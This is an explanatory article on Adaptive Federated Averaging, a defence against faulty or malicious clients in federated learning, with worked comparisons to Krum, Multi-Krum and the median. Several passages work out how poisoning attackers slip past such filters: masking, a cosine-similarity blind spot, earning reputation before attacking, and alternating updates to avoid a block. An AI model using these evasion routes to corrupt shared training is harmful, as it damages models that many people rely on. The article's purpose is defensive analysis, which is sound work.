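# Adaptive Federated Averaging: the defence by Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu against bad participants in federated learning

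## Federated averaging and the first attempts to protect it

Adaptive Federated Averaging (AFA) is a method for training one machine-learning model across many participants when some of them are faulty or malicious. Luis Muñoz-González, Kenneth Co and Emil Lupu, all of Imperial College London, proposed it in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, a preprint they posted on arXiv in September 2019. No conference or journal version appears to have followed. In each round of training, a central server discards contributions that look wrong. It also keeps a record of every participant so that it can exclude repeat offenders.

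Muñoz-González and Lupu came to the problem from research on poisoning attacks. Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from, or the contributions that go into the model, to damage or steer it. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017), which they wrote with five co-authors, showed how to compute damaging training examples directly against neural networks, which earlier attacks of this kind could not do. The attacker faces two nested problems, because she wants examples that maximise the trained model's error on clean data, but each change to an example also changes the model that training produces. Back-gradient optimisation traces the training procedure backwards to find how each poisoned example affected the final error, without storing every intermediate step.

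Label flipping is a cruder form of poisoning that needs no such calculation. The attacker gives training examples the wrong labels, for instance by marking every handwritten digit as a zero. The 2017 paper assumes that an attacker does not usually control the labels, since someone else often assigns them. But when participants hold their own data, including the labels, an attacker among them can change the labels directly.

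Lupu leads the Resilient Information Systems Security Group at Imperial College London, according to his staff profile, *Professor Emil Lupu*. In the college's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the group presents AFA directly after its poisoning research. In that research, the group found that a fixed amount of regularisation, a common way of restraining a model during training, either protects too little under attack or reduces accuracy when there is no attack. It therefore looked for ways to adjust the amount to the attack.

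### A round of federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model while the data stay where they are. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They were thinking of mobile phones, which hold typed messages and photographs that could improve a keyboard or an image classifier but that their owners may not want to upload.

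The participants are called clients, and the central computer that coordinates them is called the server. The model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts to reduce the model's errors. At the start of each round, the server picks some of the clients and sends them the current parameters. Each of them trains the model on its own data, often in several passes, and sends back an update, which in this scheme is the full set of resulting parameters. The server then combines the updates into a new shared model, and the next round begins.

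The formula for combining them is the aggregation rule. McMahan and colleagues used a weighted average, federated averaging (FA):

w(new) = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

where wₖ is the update from client k, nₖ is the number of training examples that client holds, and n is the total number held by the clients in the round. Suppose the model has a single parameter, and three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples send 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. FA gives 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 2.5, where a plain average would give 2.0.

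Averaging two trained neural networks may not produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues tried it with pairs of digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone. FA always meets the second condition, because every client in a round starts from the model the server has just sent out. Averaging in this way reduces communication, and FA needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a standard method in which clients send a single small correction each time.

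Those experiments also covered data that are not independent and identically distributed (IID) across clients. Data are IID when each client's share is a random sample of the same whole. Phone data rarely are, because each phone's data reflect one person's habits. McMahan and colleagues counted this unevenness among the defining features of federated learning. They named clients that send corrupted updates as another practical problem, but left it outside the scope of their work.

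### How one client can ruin the average

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through fault or malice. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication channels as ordinary causes. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) adds software bugs and biases in local data. The mathematical analysis assumes the worst case, in which Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule and collude.

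Muñoz-González and colleagues describe faulty, noisy and malicious clients. A faulty client sends wrong values because something has broken. A noisy client follows its instructions, but its data are degraded or unlike those of the majority. A malicious client deliberately does harm by poisoning its own training data or making up its update. Noisy clients are difficult to handle because a client with unusual data may be the one with something new for the model to learn, and the server can judge only the update because it never sees the data.

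In another example with a one-parameter model, five clients with equal amounts of data send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100. The average is 104 / 5 = 20.8, far from anything the four honest clients sent. The median, the middle value once the numbers are in order, is still 1.0.

A bad client that knows what the others are sending can also set the average exactly. To make it 5, for example, it sends 21. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates using fixed non-zero weights, as FA does, a single Byzantine client can make the result any set of parameters it likes. A less extreme update of 1.5 moves the average only from 1.0 to 1.1, but Yin and colleagues warn that moderate values like this can do significant damage and are hard to detect.

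### Krum and Multi-Krum

A natural fix is to choose the one update closest to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues showed that this fails once two clients collude. Suppose a sixth client joins the five above and sends 20.8, which is also the average of all six numbers. The sum of its squared distances to the others is about 7,841. For each honest update the same sum exceeds 10,000, because the honest updates are farther from 100. The server therefore picks 20.8, an average that the attacker who sent 100 has pulled away from the honest updates.

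Blanchard and colleagues' answer, which they named Krum after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, is to ignore distant updates when scoring. The server assumes that at most f of the n clients are bad. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and the update with the lowest score becomes the result. With the original five clients and f = 1, each update has two neighbours that count:

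| Client | Update | Nearest two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 9,781.21 + 9,801 = 19,582.21 |

Clients 1 and 4 tie, Krum resolves ties in favour of the lower client number, and the new parameter is 1.0.

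The proof that Krum works requires 2f + 2 < n. If two of five clients were bad and the server set f = 2, only one neighbour would count towards each update's score, so the two bad clients could both send 100 and each get a perfect score of zero. When the inequality holds, at least two of the neighbours that count towards a bad update's score are honest, so the update cannot score well unless it is close to them.

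Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum for clients that send gradients, meaning the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, although a server can apply the same rule to full sets of parameters. Their proof also assumes that honest gradients are independent samples scattered around the true one, and that the true gradient is long compared with the scatter. With five clients, one of them an attacker, it must be more than about 4.2 times as long. Gradients shrink as a model approaches its best parameters, so the second assumption fails towards the end of training, and attackers can then hide in the ordinary disagreement between honest clients. The proof therefore guarantees only that the model gets near a good solution.

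Krum also wastes most of the clients' work, because it keeps only one update. Multi-Krum averages m updates instead. In the first version, which Blanchard and colleagues called m-Krum, the server runs Krum, sets the chosen update aside, and repeats until it has m updates. They also suggested a variant that needs less computation, in which the server scores all updates once and averages the m with the lowest scores. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) define Multi-Krum this way in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. With m = 4, Multi-Krum averages the four honest updates in the example and again gets 1.0. On real models, averaging helps because random errors in the honest updates partly cancel.

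Blanchard and colleagues left open whether Multi-Krum was provably safe. Bareilles and colleagues supplied a bound on how far a rule's output can be from the honest average, measured as the squared distance divided by the variance among the honest updates. With five clients, one attacker and m = 4, their formulas give a ceiling of about 4.4 for Multi-Krum and 7.8 for Krum. The actual damage may be smaller, but the lower ceiling is consistent with the preference for Multi-Krum that Bareilles and colleagues found among practitioners.

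### The coordinate-wise median

The median needs no estimate of f, but it has to be adapted because each client sends a list of numbers, and a set of lists has no obvious middle the way a set of single numbers does. The coordinate-wise median, which Muñoz-González and colleagues abbreviate to COMED, takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter separately. One of the networks in the AFA experiments has roughly 535,000 parameters, so each round requires that many medians.

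Yin and colleagues worked out how much accuracy this costs. Let each of K clients hold s examples, and let a fraction α of the clients be Byzantine. For a class of well-behaved learning problems (those with a strongly convex loss, roughly a single bowl-shaped valley), no method can reduce the error below the order of

(1/√s) · (α + 1/√K)

The median reaches this limit, up to minor factors, when each client has at least about as many examples as there are clients. The harm attackers can do then stays in proportion to their share of the clients, whereas under a plain average one attacker can do unlimited harm.

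This analysis assumes that clients hold equal amounts of IID data, and the rule can behave oddly when they don't. If three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which no client sent and which discards everything they learned. A plain average would keep a third of each client's values.

Krum, Multi-Krum and the median are still standard references. In *Federated Learning Security*, Martinez del Rincon and Alouani list all three among current methods, but caution that such methods often assume malicious updates look significantly different from normal ones. They also note that secure aggregation, which protects privacy by hiding individual contributions from the server, can make malicious updates harder to spot.

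### Where these rules fell short

Muñoz-González and colleagues had three complaints about the robust rules available in 2019. The first is that the rules ignore how much data each client has. In the earlier case of clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples, the median of their updates is 2.0, although the client that sent 3.0 holds more than half of the data. Krum and Multi-Krum also count every client equally. This matters little when clients hold similar amounts of data, but phones and hospitals hold different amounts. One advantage of ignoring the amounts is that a client cannot gain influence by overstating its nₖ, which the server cannot check directly when the data never leave the client.

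They also objected to the amount of computation. Krum compares every pair of updates, so ten clients require 45 comparisons and a hundred require 4,950, each over every parameter in the model. The objection is weaker against the median, because its computation grows only in proportion to the number of clients, as FA's does. Finding a median is still slower than adding numbers, and the server has to do it for every parameter.

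Their last objection was that none of these rules keeps track of how clients behaved in earlier rounds, so a client that sends bad updates can keep taking part. Even if the rule neutralises its update every time, the server still sends it the model, waits for its reply and uses computation to process the result. Blanchard and colleagues had mentioned an alternative in their proof that weighted averages cannot withstand Byzantine clients. The server could cancel such a client's influence by setting its weight to zero, but it would first have to identify the client.

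## How AFA finds bad updates within a round

AFA identifies suspect clients by comparing each update with an average of all the updates. The server first computes

w = Σ (pₖnₖ / N) · wₖ

where wₖ and nₖ are again client k's update and number of training examples, and N is the sum of all the pₖnₖ, which makes the weights add up to one. The new factor, pₖ, is the client's reliability score, AFA's running estimate of the probability that the client sends good updates. All clients start with the same score, so in the first round this average is the same as FA's.

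The server then measures how well each update agrees with the average. Muñoz-González and colleagues use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions.

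Suppose a model has two parameters and five clients have equal weight. Four honest clients send (1, 0) and a bad one sends (0, 1), so the average is (0.8, 0.2). The cosine similarity to this average is 0.97 for each honest update and 0.24 for the bad one.

Next, the server computes the mean, the median and the standard deviation σ of the similarities. A few unusually low values pull the mean below the median, and a few unusually high ones push it above, so comparing the two shows at which end to look for bad updates. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

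1. If the mean is below the median, the server discards every update whose similarity is less than the median minus ξσ. The number ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets how far an update may stray, and it starts at 2.
2. Otherwise, the server discards every update whose similarity is greater than the median plus ξσ.
3. The server raises ξ by a fixed step Δξ, which is 0.5 in the AFA experiments. If it has discarded anything, it makes another pass over the remaining updates, with a new average and new similarities.
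4. When a pass removes nothing, the average of the remaining updates becomes the new shared model.

In the example, the mean is 0.82, the median is 0.97 and σ is 0.29. Because the mean is below the median, the server looks at the low end, where the cut-off is 0.97 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.39, and discards the bad update. On the second pass, the server finds four identical updates and stops.

### Why a high similarity can be suspicious

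AFA can discard an update for being too similar to the average. This is needed because the average includes the bad updates, and a huge one can pull the average almost entirely in its own direction. If the bad client sends (0, 100) instead of (0, 1), the average becomes (0.8, 20). The bad update now has a similarity of 0.999, while the honest ones have 0.04. The mean similarity, 0.23, is above the median, so the server searches the high end and discards anything above 0.81, which removes only the bad update.

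The prose of the AFA paper misprints the test for the high end as "less than the median plus ξσ", whereas the algorithm printed beside it correctly has "greater than". With the sign from the prose, the server would discard the four honest updates in this example and keep the bad one.

Muñoz-González and colleagues expect stealthy attackers at the low end, along with noisy clients whose data differ from the majority's and faulty clients that send very small values. At the high end, they expect colluding attackers who make little effort to hide and faulty clients that send very large values.

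AFA can miss a bad update that falls between these two cases. If the bad client sends (0, 4), the average is (0.8, 0.8), which lies at 45 degrees to all five updates. Every similarity is then 0.71, σ is zero and the server discards nothing, although the average is far from what the honest clients sent. The bad update is four times as long as the others, but AFA doesn't detect this because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length.

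Muñoz-González and colleagues note that AFA can also use other measures, such as ordinary (Euclidean) distance. This distance would work here, because the bad update lies 3.3 from the average, above the upper cut-off of 2.8, while the honest ones lie 0.8 from it.

Another remedy is to compare updates with a reference point that a single client cannot shift as far. *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) describes a filter for networks in which clients exchange models with their neighbours. The filter measures each model's cosine distance from the median of the models received. In the example, the coordinate-wise median is (1, 0) whatever the fifth client sends, so an update of (0, 4) has a similarity of 0 and the honest ones have 1. Unlike AFA, however, this filter needs an estimate of the number of bad clients, f, because it keeps a fixed number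 of models, K − f − 1 out of K.

### Why the filter repeats

One pass is often not enough, because a very bad update increases σ, which loosens the cut-off and lets milder bad updates through. Suppose that seven honest clients have a similarity of 0.99 and three bad ones have 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. To make the effect of the cut-off easier to follow, suppose also that these values stay fixed, although in reality each removal changes the average and therefore the similarities. The median is 0.99 throughout.

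| Pass | ξ | Mean | σ | Cut-off | Similarity discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.958 | 0.060 | 0.871 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.976 | 0.029 | 0.916 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.985 | 0.013 | 0.950 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 | none |

AFA only just removes the client at 0.95, since the unrounded cut-off is 0.9503. The outcome depends on whether the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the number of clients or by one less, which Muñoz-González and colleagues don't specify. The table uses the number of clients. With one less, the third cut-off is 0.9476 and the last bad client stays.

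Repeating the search also lets the server deal with a mixture of bad clients. Each pass searches only one end of the range of similarity scores, so the server may have to remove a huge update before it can find a weaker attack at the other end.

Muñoz-González and colleagues raise ξ between passes to avoid discarding too many good updates. If the similarities of 100 honest clients followed a bell curve, about 2.3% would lie beyond 2σ on the side the server searches, so the first pass would discard about two honest updates. Each removal also shrinks σ and moves the cut-off inwards, so with ξ fixed at 2, the server could keep discarding honest updates on later passes. With ξ at 2.5, only about 0.6% of a bell curve lies beyond the cut-off.

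Later passes are also more lenient towards bad clients, so an attacker can sacrifice one client to protect others. With seven honest clients at 0.99 and two bad ones at 0.90, the first cut-off is 0.915, and the server discards both bad updates. If a third bad client joins at 0.20, it raises σ so much that the first cut-off drops to 0.52, and the server discards only that client's update. In the second pass, ξ is 2.5 and the cut-off is 0.896, so the two bad updates at 0.90 stay and the filter stops.

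Statisticians call this masking. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in its statistics handbook that repeated use of Grubbs' test, which looks for one outlier at a time, may stop too soon when masking is significant. The example shows that AFA can also stop too soon, even though it can discard several updates in one pass.

AFA can also miss a bad client when the group is small. If four of five clients have identical similarities, the fifth lies exactly 2.5σ from the median however much it differs, because its own deviation increases σ. The first pass can remove it, but a second pass with ξ = 2.5 cannot. So if two of six clients are bad and the first pass removes only one, later passes may be unable to remove the other.

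The right settings therefore depend on the number of clients and on how much honest updates differ. Grama, Musat, Muñoz-González and colleagues studied hospital data in *Robust Aggregation for Adaptive Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2020). They describe AFA's settings as a way to accept or reject updates more readily, depending on the scenario and how varied the data are, and leave the search for settings that work more generally to future research.

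### The honest majority and its limits

AFA assumes that more than half of the clients in a round are good. When honest values are in the majority, the median always lies between two of them, as Blanchard and colleagues note in their work on Krum. Muñoz-González and colleagues infer that the median similarity must belong to a good client, which is slightly too strong because a bad client can have the median similarity.

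AFA assumes that more than half of the clients taking part in a round are good. If the server picks only some of its clients, it may break this assumption by chance. If 30 of 100 clients are bad and the server picks ten at random, at least five of the ten will be bad in about 14% of rounds. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by using every client in every round, except those AFA had blocked.

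The filter can also fail when most clients are honest. In the blind-spot example, four of the five clients were honest, and the median similarity was an honest client's value. But the similarities were measured against an average that the bad client had already moved.

A bad update can also pass if it differs from the average no more than honest updates do. In the table above, the client at 0.95 stood out because every honest client was at 0.99. Suppose instead that seven honest clients have similarities of 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and that one bad client is again at 0.95. The median is 0.955 and σ is 0.019. The mean is slightly above the median, so the server searches the high end, where the cut-off is 0.993, and discards nothing. It would have discarded nothing at the low end either, because the cut-off there would have been 0.917.

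How much honest updates differ depends largely on the clients' data. In *FedRAD*, a paper proposing a later defence, Sturluson, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) point out that label-flipping clients train in the same way as honest ones. Their parameters therefore have a similar distribution, and similarity measures struggle to pick them out when the data are not IID. Such data also make AFA more likely to reject honest clients, because one with unusual data can look like an attacker. A wider cut-off keeps more of these honest clients but lets more bad updates through.

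An update that passes in this way does limited harm in one round, but the harm can build up. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, studied attackers who hide small changes within the random variation of honest gradients. These changes can't be detected in any single round, but they add up if they all push the model the same way. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any method that ignores which client sent what in earlier rounds can be left with an error that remains however long training lasts. This error grows with the share of bad clients and with the variance of the honest gradients.

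That proof doesn't cover AFA, because AFA's reliability scores carry information from one round to the next. However, AFA bases these scores on the filter's results and counts any update that passes as good. A client whose updates stay within the spread of honest ones therefore builds up a good score while it pushes the model off course.

### Computational cost

With K clients and a model of d parameters, averaging the updates and measuring each one's similarity to the average both take a number of operations proportional to Kd. Finding the median of the K similarities adds very little. Krum compares updates in pairs, so its number of operations is proportional to K²d. With 100 clients and the network of about 535,000 parameters, Kd is about 53.5 million and K²d is about 5.35 billion.

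Computing the coordinate-wise median also takes on the order of Kd operations, but it requires a median for every parameter, while AFA needs only one median per pass. A filter that compared updates with the coordinate-wise median would lose much of that advantage because it would have to compute all those medians first.

Muñoz-González and colleagues timed the server on a desktop computer with an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. They trained a model on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, for 100 rounds with 100 honest clients, and left out network delays. These are the average times per round:

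| Aggregation rule | Server time |
|---|---|
| FA | 0.03 s |
| AFA | 0.35 s |
| Coordinate-wise median | 3.68 s |
| Multi-Krum | 4.51 s |

AFA's time includes updating the reliability scores and checking whether to block any participants. AFA was more than ten times as fast as the median and almost thirteen times as fast as Multi-Krum, though it took nearly twelve times as long as FA. The gap between Multi-Krum and the median is much smaller than their theoretical complexity suggests, so the figures also reflect how efficiently each rule runs on a particular machine.

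Muñoz-González and colleagues expect AFA to be faster still when some clients are bad, because the server has fewer updates to process once it has blocked those clients. Until then, bad clients may make AFA slower, because after every pass that discards an update, the server has to average the remaining updates and measure their similarities again.

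## How AFA scores clients and blocks repeat offenders

By the end of each round, the filter has labelled every client good or bad. The server adds this label to the client's record, which it uses to decide how much weight to give the client's next update and whether to block the client.

### From verdicts to a reliability score

AFA treats each client as having an unknown probability, x, of sending a good update. The server cannot observe x, so it holds a belief about it in the form of a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape:

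height of the curve at x ∝ x^(α − 1) · (1 − x)^(β − 1)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If α and β are equal, the curve is symmetrical around 0.5. A larger α shifts it towards 1 and a larger β towards 0. As both numbers grow, the curve narrows, which means that the belief becomes more certain.

The server uses Bayes' theorem to update its belief about a client, multiplying the curve that represents this belief by the probability of the verdict it has just observed. A good verdict has probability x, so multiplying by it raises α by one, while a bad verdict has probability 1 − x and raises β by one. The server can therefore update the curve just by counting the client's good and bad verdicts.

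Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, had proposed the same counting for rating traders in online markets such as eBay. They start from Beta(1, 1), which is a flat line, so seven good outcomes and one bad one give Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.8. Muñoz-González and colleagues start every client at Beta(3, 3), which is equivalent to a flat line plus two good and two bad verdicts. After g good and b bad verdicts, the belief is Beta(3 + g, 3 + b), and the reliability score is its mean:

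p = (3 + g) / (6 + g + b)

This score is the factor pₖ in the next round's average. Suppose that after ten rounds one client has 600 examples and five good verdicts, while another has 400 examples and ten good verdicts. Their scores are 8/16 = 0.5 and 13/16 = 0.81, so the first client counts as 300 examples and the second as 325. If the server picks only some of the clients in a round, the other clients' scores do not change.

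All verdicts count equally. A client whose update narrowly missed the cut-off loses as much as one that sent random numbers.

### A hidden Markov model that only counts

Muñoz-González and colleagues call this scheme a hidden Markov model. In such a model, a system moves between hidden states with certain probabilities, and an observer sees only the outcomes, which depend on the current state. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives the example of a program that switches between a normal mode and a do-not-disturb mode. In one of the paper's models, the system has a 1% chance of leaving its reliable state at each step, and in the other state it fails 95% of the time. An observer who knew these probabilities could conclude from a few failures in a row that the system had probably changed state.

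AFA's equations have no such step. The belief at the end of one round becomes the starting belief for the next, unchanged. This is equivalent to assuming that x never changes, which is why ElSalamouny and colleagues call the plain Beta model static. The score depends only on the total numbers of good and bad verdicts, so a client with ten good verdicts followed by ten bad ones has a score of 13/26 = 0.5, the same as a client whose twenty verdicts alternated between good and bad.

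A common remedy is to discount old evidence. Jøsang and Ismail included a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the old counts whenever new evidence arrives. ElSalamouny and colleagues give the example of five successes followed by one failure, starting from Beta(1, 1). The plain count puts the probability of another success at 0.75, but halving the old counts at every step lowers it to about 0.5.

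Discounting limits how certain the estimate can become. With a factor of 0.9, the discounted counts never add up to more than ten, however long a client has taken part. If a client's behaviour is constant, discounting throws away good evidence.

### When the server blocks a client

The server blocks a client permanently once it is sufficiently sure that x is no more than one half. In symbols, the condition is

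Pr(x ≤ 0.5) > δ

where the server calculates the probability from the client's Beta distribution. Muñoz-González and colleagues give δ as 0.95 in two places and as 0.5 in a third. The second value must be a slip, because it would block a new client after a single bad verdict.

The probability is easy to check by hand. When α and β are whole numbers, it equals the chance of getting at least α heads in α + β − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For a new client that receives only bad verdicts, it rises as follows:

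| Bad verdicts | Belief | Reliability score | Pr(x ≤ 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(3, 3) | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 1 | Beta(3, 4) | 0.43 | 0.656 |
| 2 | Beta(3, 5) | 0.38 | 0.773 |
| 3 | Beta(3, 6) | 0.33 | 0.855 |
| 4 | Beta(3, 7) | 0.30 | 0.910 |
| 5 | Beta(3, 8) | 0.27 | 0.945 |
| 6 | Beta(3, 9) | 0.25 | 0.967 |

By this arithmetic, blocking a client takes six bad verdicts, but Muñoz-González and colleagues give a minimum of five rounds. They may have numbered the rounds from zero, which would put the sixth verdict in round 5. A starting belief of Beta(2, 2) would also explain the difference, since a block would then take five bad verdicts, compared with nine for Beta(10, 10). They warn that small starting values catch bad clients sooner but also make it easier to block honest ones.

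A client with a good record is much slower to reach the threshold:

| Good verdicts so far | Bad verdicts in a row before a block | Reliability score at the block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 13 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 33 | 0.39 |

An attacker could exploit this by behaving well at first. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other.

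AFA's delay in blocking an attacker does limited damage, because the filter can still discard each bad update as it arrives. But the attacker's score falls slowly, and that score affects the average the filter compares every update with. After 20 good verdicts and 10 bad ones, the attacker's score is 23/36 = 0.64. An honest client with 30 good verdicts has a score of 0.92, so the attacker still has about 70% of an honest client's weight in that average for the same amount of data.

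A client can also avoid a block indefinitely by alternating good and bad updates, starting with a good one. The probability used to decide on a block never rises above 0.5 as long as at least half of the client's verdicts so far are good.

### Which bad clients AFA caught

In the 2019 experiments, 30% of the clients were bad, which meant 3 out of 10 or 30 out of 100. Some sent parameters with large random errors, and AFA blocked every one of these on all four datasets, after an average of 5.0 to 5.2 rounds. Others flipped labels or trained on noisy data. For these, the table gives the share that AFA blocked, with the average number of rounds it took in brackets:

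| Dataset | Label flipping, 10 clients | Label flipping, 100 clients | Noisy data, 10 clients | Noisy data, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% (13.7) | 100% (5.0) | 100% (5.0) | 100% (9.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% (6.6) | 100% (5.0) | 100% (5.0) | 100% (7.6) |
| Spambase (emails) | 100% (5.1) | 100% (5.8) | 100% (7.4) | 100% (5.6) |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 90% (8.0) | 100% (13.1) | 20% (32.7) | 2.7% (84.1) |

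The longer blocking times show that the filter passed some bad updates at first. Under the blocking rule, for example, a client that the server blocks after 13 verdicts has received ten bad ones and three good ones. On MNIST with ten clients, the server took slightly more than 13 verdicts on average to block a label flipper.

AFA detected only 2.7% of the noisy clients on CIFAR-10, or about 8 of 300 across ten runs. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that these clients did not reduce AFA's accuracy. The noisy clients did not reduce the accuracy of plain federated averaging either, so the noise seems to have been too mild to matter in that test.

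More seriously, the results don't include how many honest clients AFA blocked. A 100% detection rate is less impressive if the server also blocked honest clients to reach it.

Blocking also reduces communication. Muñoz-González and colleagues put the reduction at 28.5% when the bad clients send random errors, which matches 30% of the clients being blocked after five of 100 rounds (0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285). If they were blocked after five rounds of a 20-round run, the reduction would be 22.5%, and with no bad clients there would be none. For the noisy clients on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and 100 rounds, it would be about 0.1%.

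### Honest clients blocked in a study of medical data

Grama and colleagues studied the blocking of honest clients. They simulated hospitals training a shared diagnostic model and compared AFA with federated averaging, Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median. To predict diabetes, they used a dataset of 768 women's records and divided 614 of these among ten clients, with between 39 and 80 records each. They also used a heart disease dataset, splitting its 207 training records equally among five clients. The bad clients either flipped labels or sent noisy parameters.

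The study also added two privacy measures, which make AFA's task harder because they change honest updates too. For differential privacy, each client released only 10% of its parameters and added random noise so that no single patient's record had much effect on what the client revealed. The second measure, k-anonymity, makes records less specific until each combination of identifying details fits at least k patients, in this case four. In the diabetes data, those details were age and number of pregnancies.

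On the heart data with differential privacy, AFA blocked three of the five clients, two bad and one honest. The remaining two held about 83 of the 207 training records. Grama and colleagues report that losing the honest client did not affect the final model. They also found that AFA could block honest clients on the diabetes data unless they tuned its settings carefully, though the blocking usually happened late in training, when it did little harm. A hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's might still object to being blocked, since the model would learn nothing more from its data.

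They conclude that AFA "consistently outperforms" the other methods when there are bad clients. Their own results with bad clients are more mixed:

| Data | Privacy measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Differential privacy | Multi-Krum did best |
| Diabetes | k-anonymity | All four methods performed similarly |
| Heart disease | Differential privacy | AFA and the median did best, with about 9% error |
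| Heart disease | k-anonymity | All four methods failed |

In the last case, AFA blocked both bad clients, in rounds 5 and 21, but the model's error still grew. Removing the attackers was not enough when the remaining data were too few or too coarse to learn from. The study supports the narrower conclusion that AFA can identify bad clients despite privacy noise but may remove honest ones too. It used only five or ten clients and small datasets, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

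### Reputation schemes since AFA

Several recent defences also keep a record of each client, but they do not appear to be based on AFA. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) credits its Beta model to Jøsang and Ismail. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) and *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) do not cite AFA.

OpenCLAW-Nexus, a system for networks without a central server, is the closest to AFA mathematically. It weights each update by the amount of data times a Beta reputation, as AFA does, but it multiplies the old counts by 0.95 every round. If AFA discounted its verdicts the same way, the client with 20 good verdicts would reach the blocking threshold after about 20 bad ones instead of 33.

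The verdicts also come from a different test, in which at least three other participants check whether an update improves the model's accuracy on a public set of images, and the majority decides. This test doesn't rely on similarity, but it needs public data that everyone trusts.

Jia and colleagues reduce the weight of low-scoring participants in the average instead of removing them. An honest newcomer therefore keeps some influence, but so does an attacker, and a large enough update can still ruin the average despite its small weight. The network votes on each new model before accepting it, so it can still reject a ruined average. In their tests, good and bad participants' reputations took about 50 rounds to separate, and until then the method did about as well as federated averaging. They acknowledge that an attacker could still build up a reputation before attacking, and that discounting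 is only a partial defence.

FLARE, by Younesi and colleagues, addresses AFA's all-or-nothing treatment of clients. They argue that permanent exclusion punishes honest clients that have unusual data or a temporary network fault. Their server gives trusted clients full weight and suspicious ones partial weight. It leaves out only those with the lowest scores, and these can recover later. A score rises by 0.05 after good behaviour and falls by 0.15 after suspicious behaviour, so it stays level over time if the server flags the client in one round out of four, whereas AFA lets a client be flagged in almost half of its rounds without blocking it.

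FLARE's scores still depend on its ability to recognise a bad update. Younesi and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed attackers and false alarms. F1 was 0.92 on MNIST against attackers that behaved honestly 70% of the time. When colluding attackers imitated the statistics of honest updates, F1 fell to 0.29 on CIFAR-10 and 0.23 on a set of house-number photographs.

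Bouchiha and Blanc examined this dependence. They took the rates at which several filters flagged honest and malicious clients, simulated random flags at those rates, and calculated the resulting reputations. Honest clients had lower reputations under filters that often flagged them. This result follows partly from how the simulation was set up, but it applies to AFA too, since AFA's scores also depend on which clients a filter flags.

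One of the schemes they tested, SSMTD, combines cosine similarity with a hidden Markov model, as AFA does. It caught at least 96% of malicious clients but also flagged between 29% and 47% of honest ones, probably because it uses the median as its cut-off and so discards about half of the clients every round. With 20 clients, 6 of them malicious, at least 4 of the 14 honest ones (29%) would be discarded. AFA's cut-off lies well beyond the median, so it should flag fewer honest clients. But if AFA did flag an honest client 47% of the time, the client's score would settle near 0.53, and a chance run of flags early in training could get it blocked permanently.

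## How AFA compares with Multi-Krum, the median and later defences

Muñoz-González and colleagues compared AFA with federated averaging, Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median on four datasets. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 each supplied 50,000 training images in ten classes. Spambase supplied 3,680 emails, which the model classified as spam or non-spam by the presence or absence of 54 keywords. The team split the training data equally and at random among 10 or 100 clients, and repeated every experiment with ten random splits.

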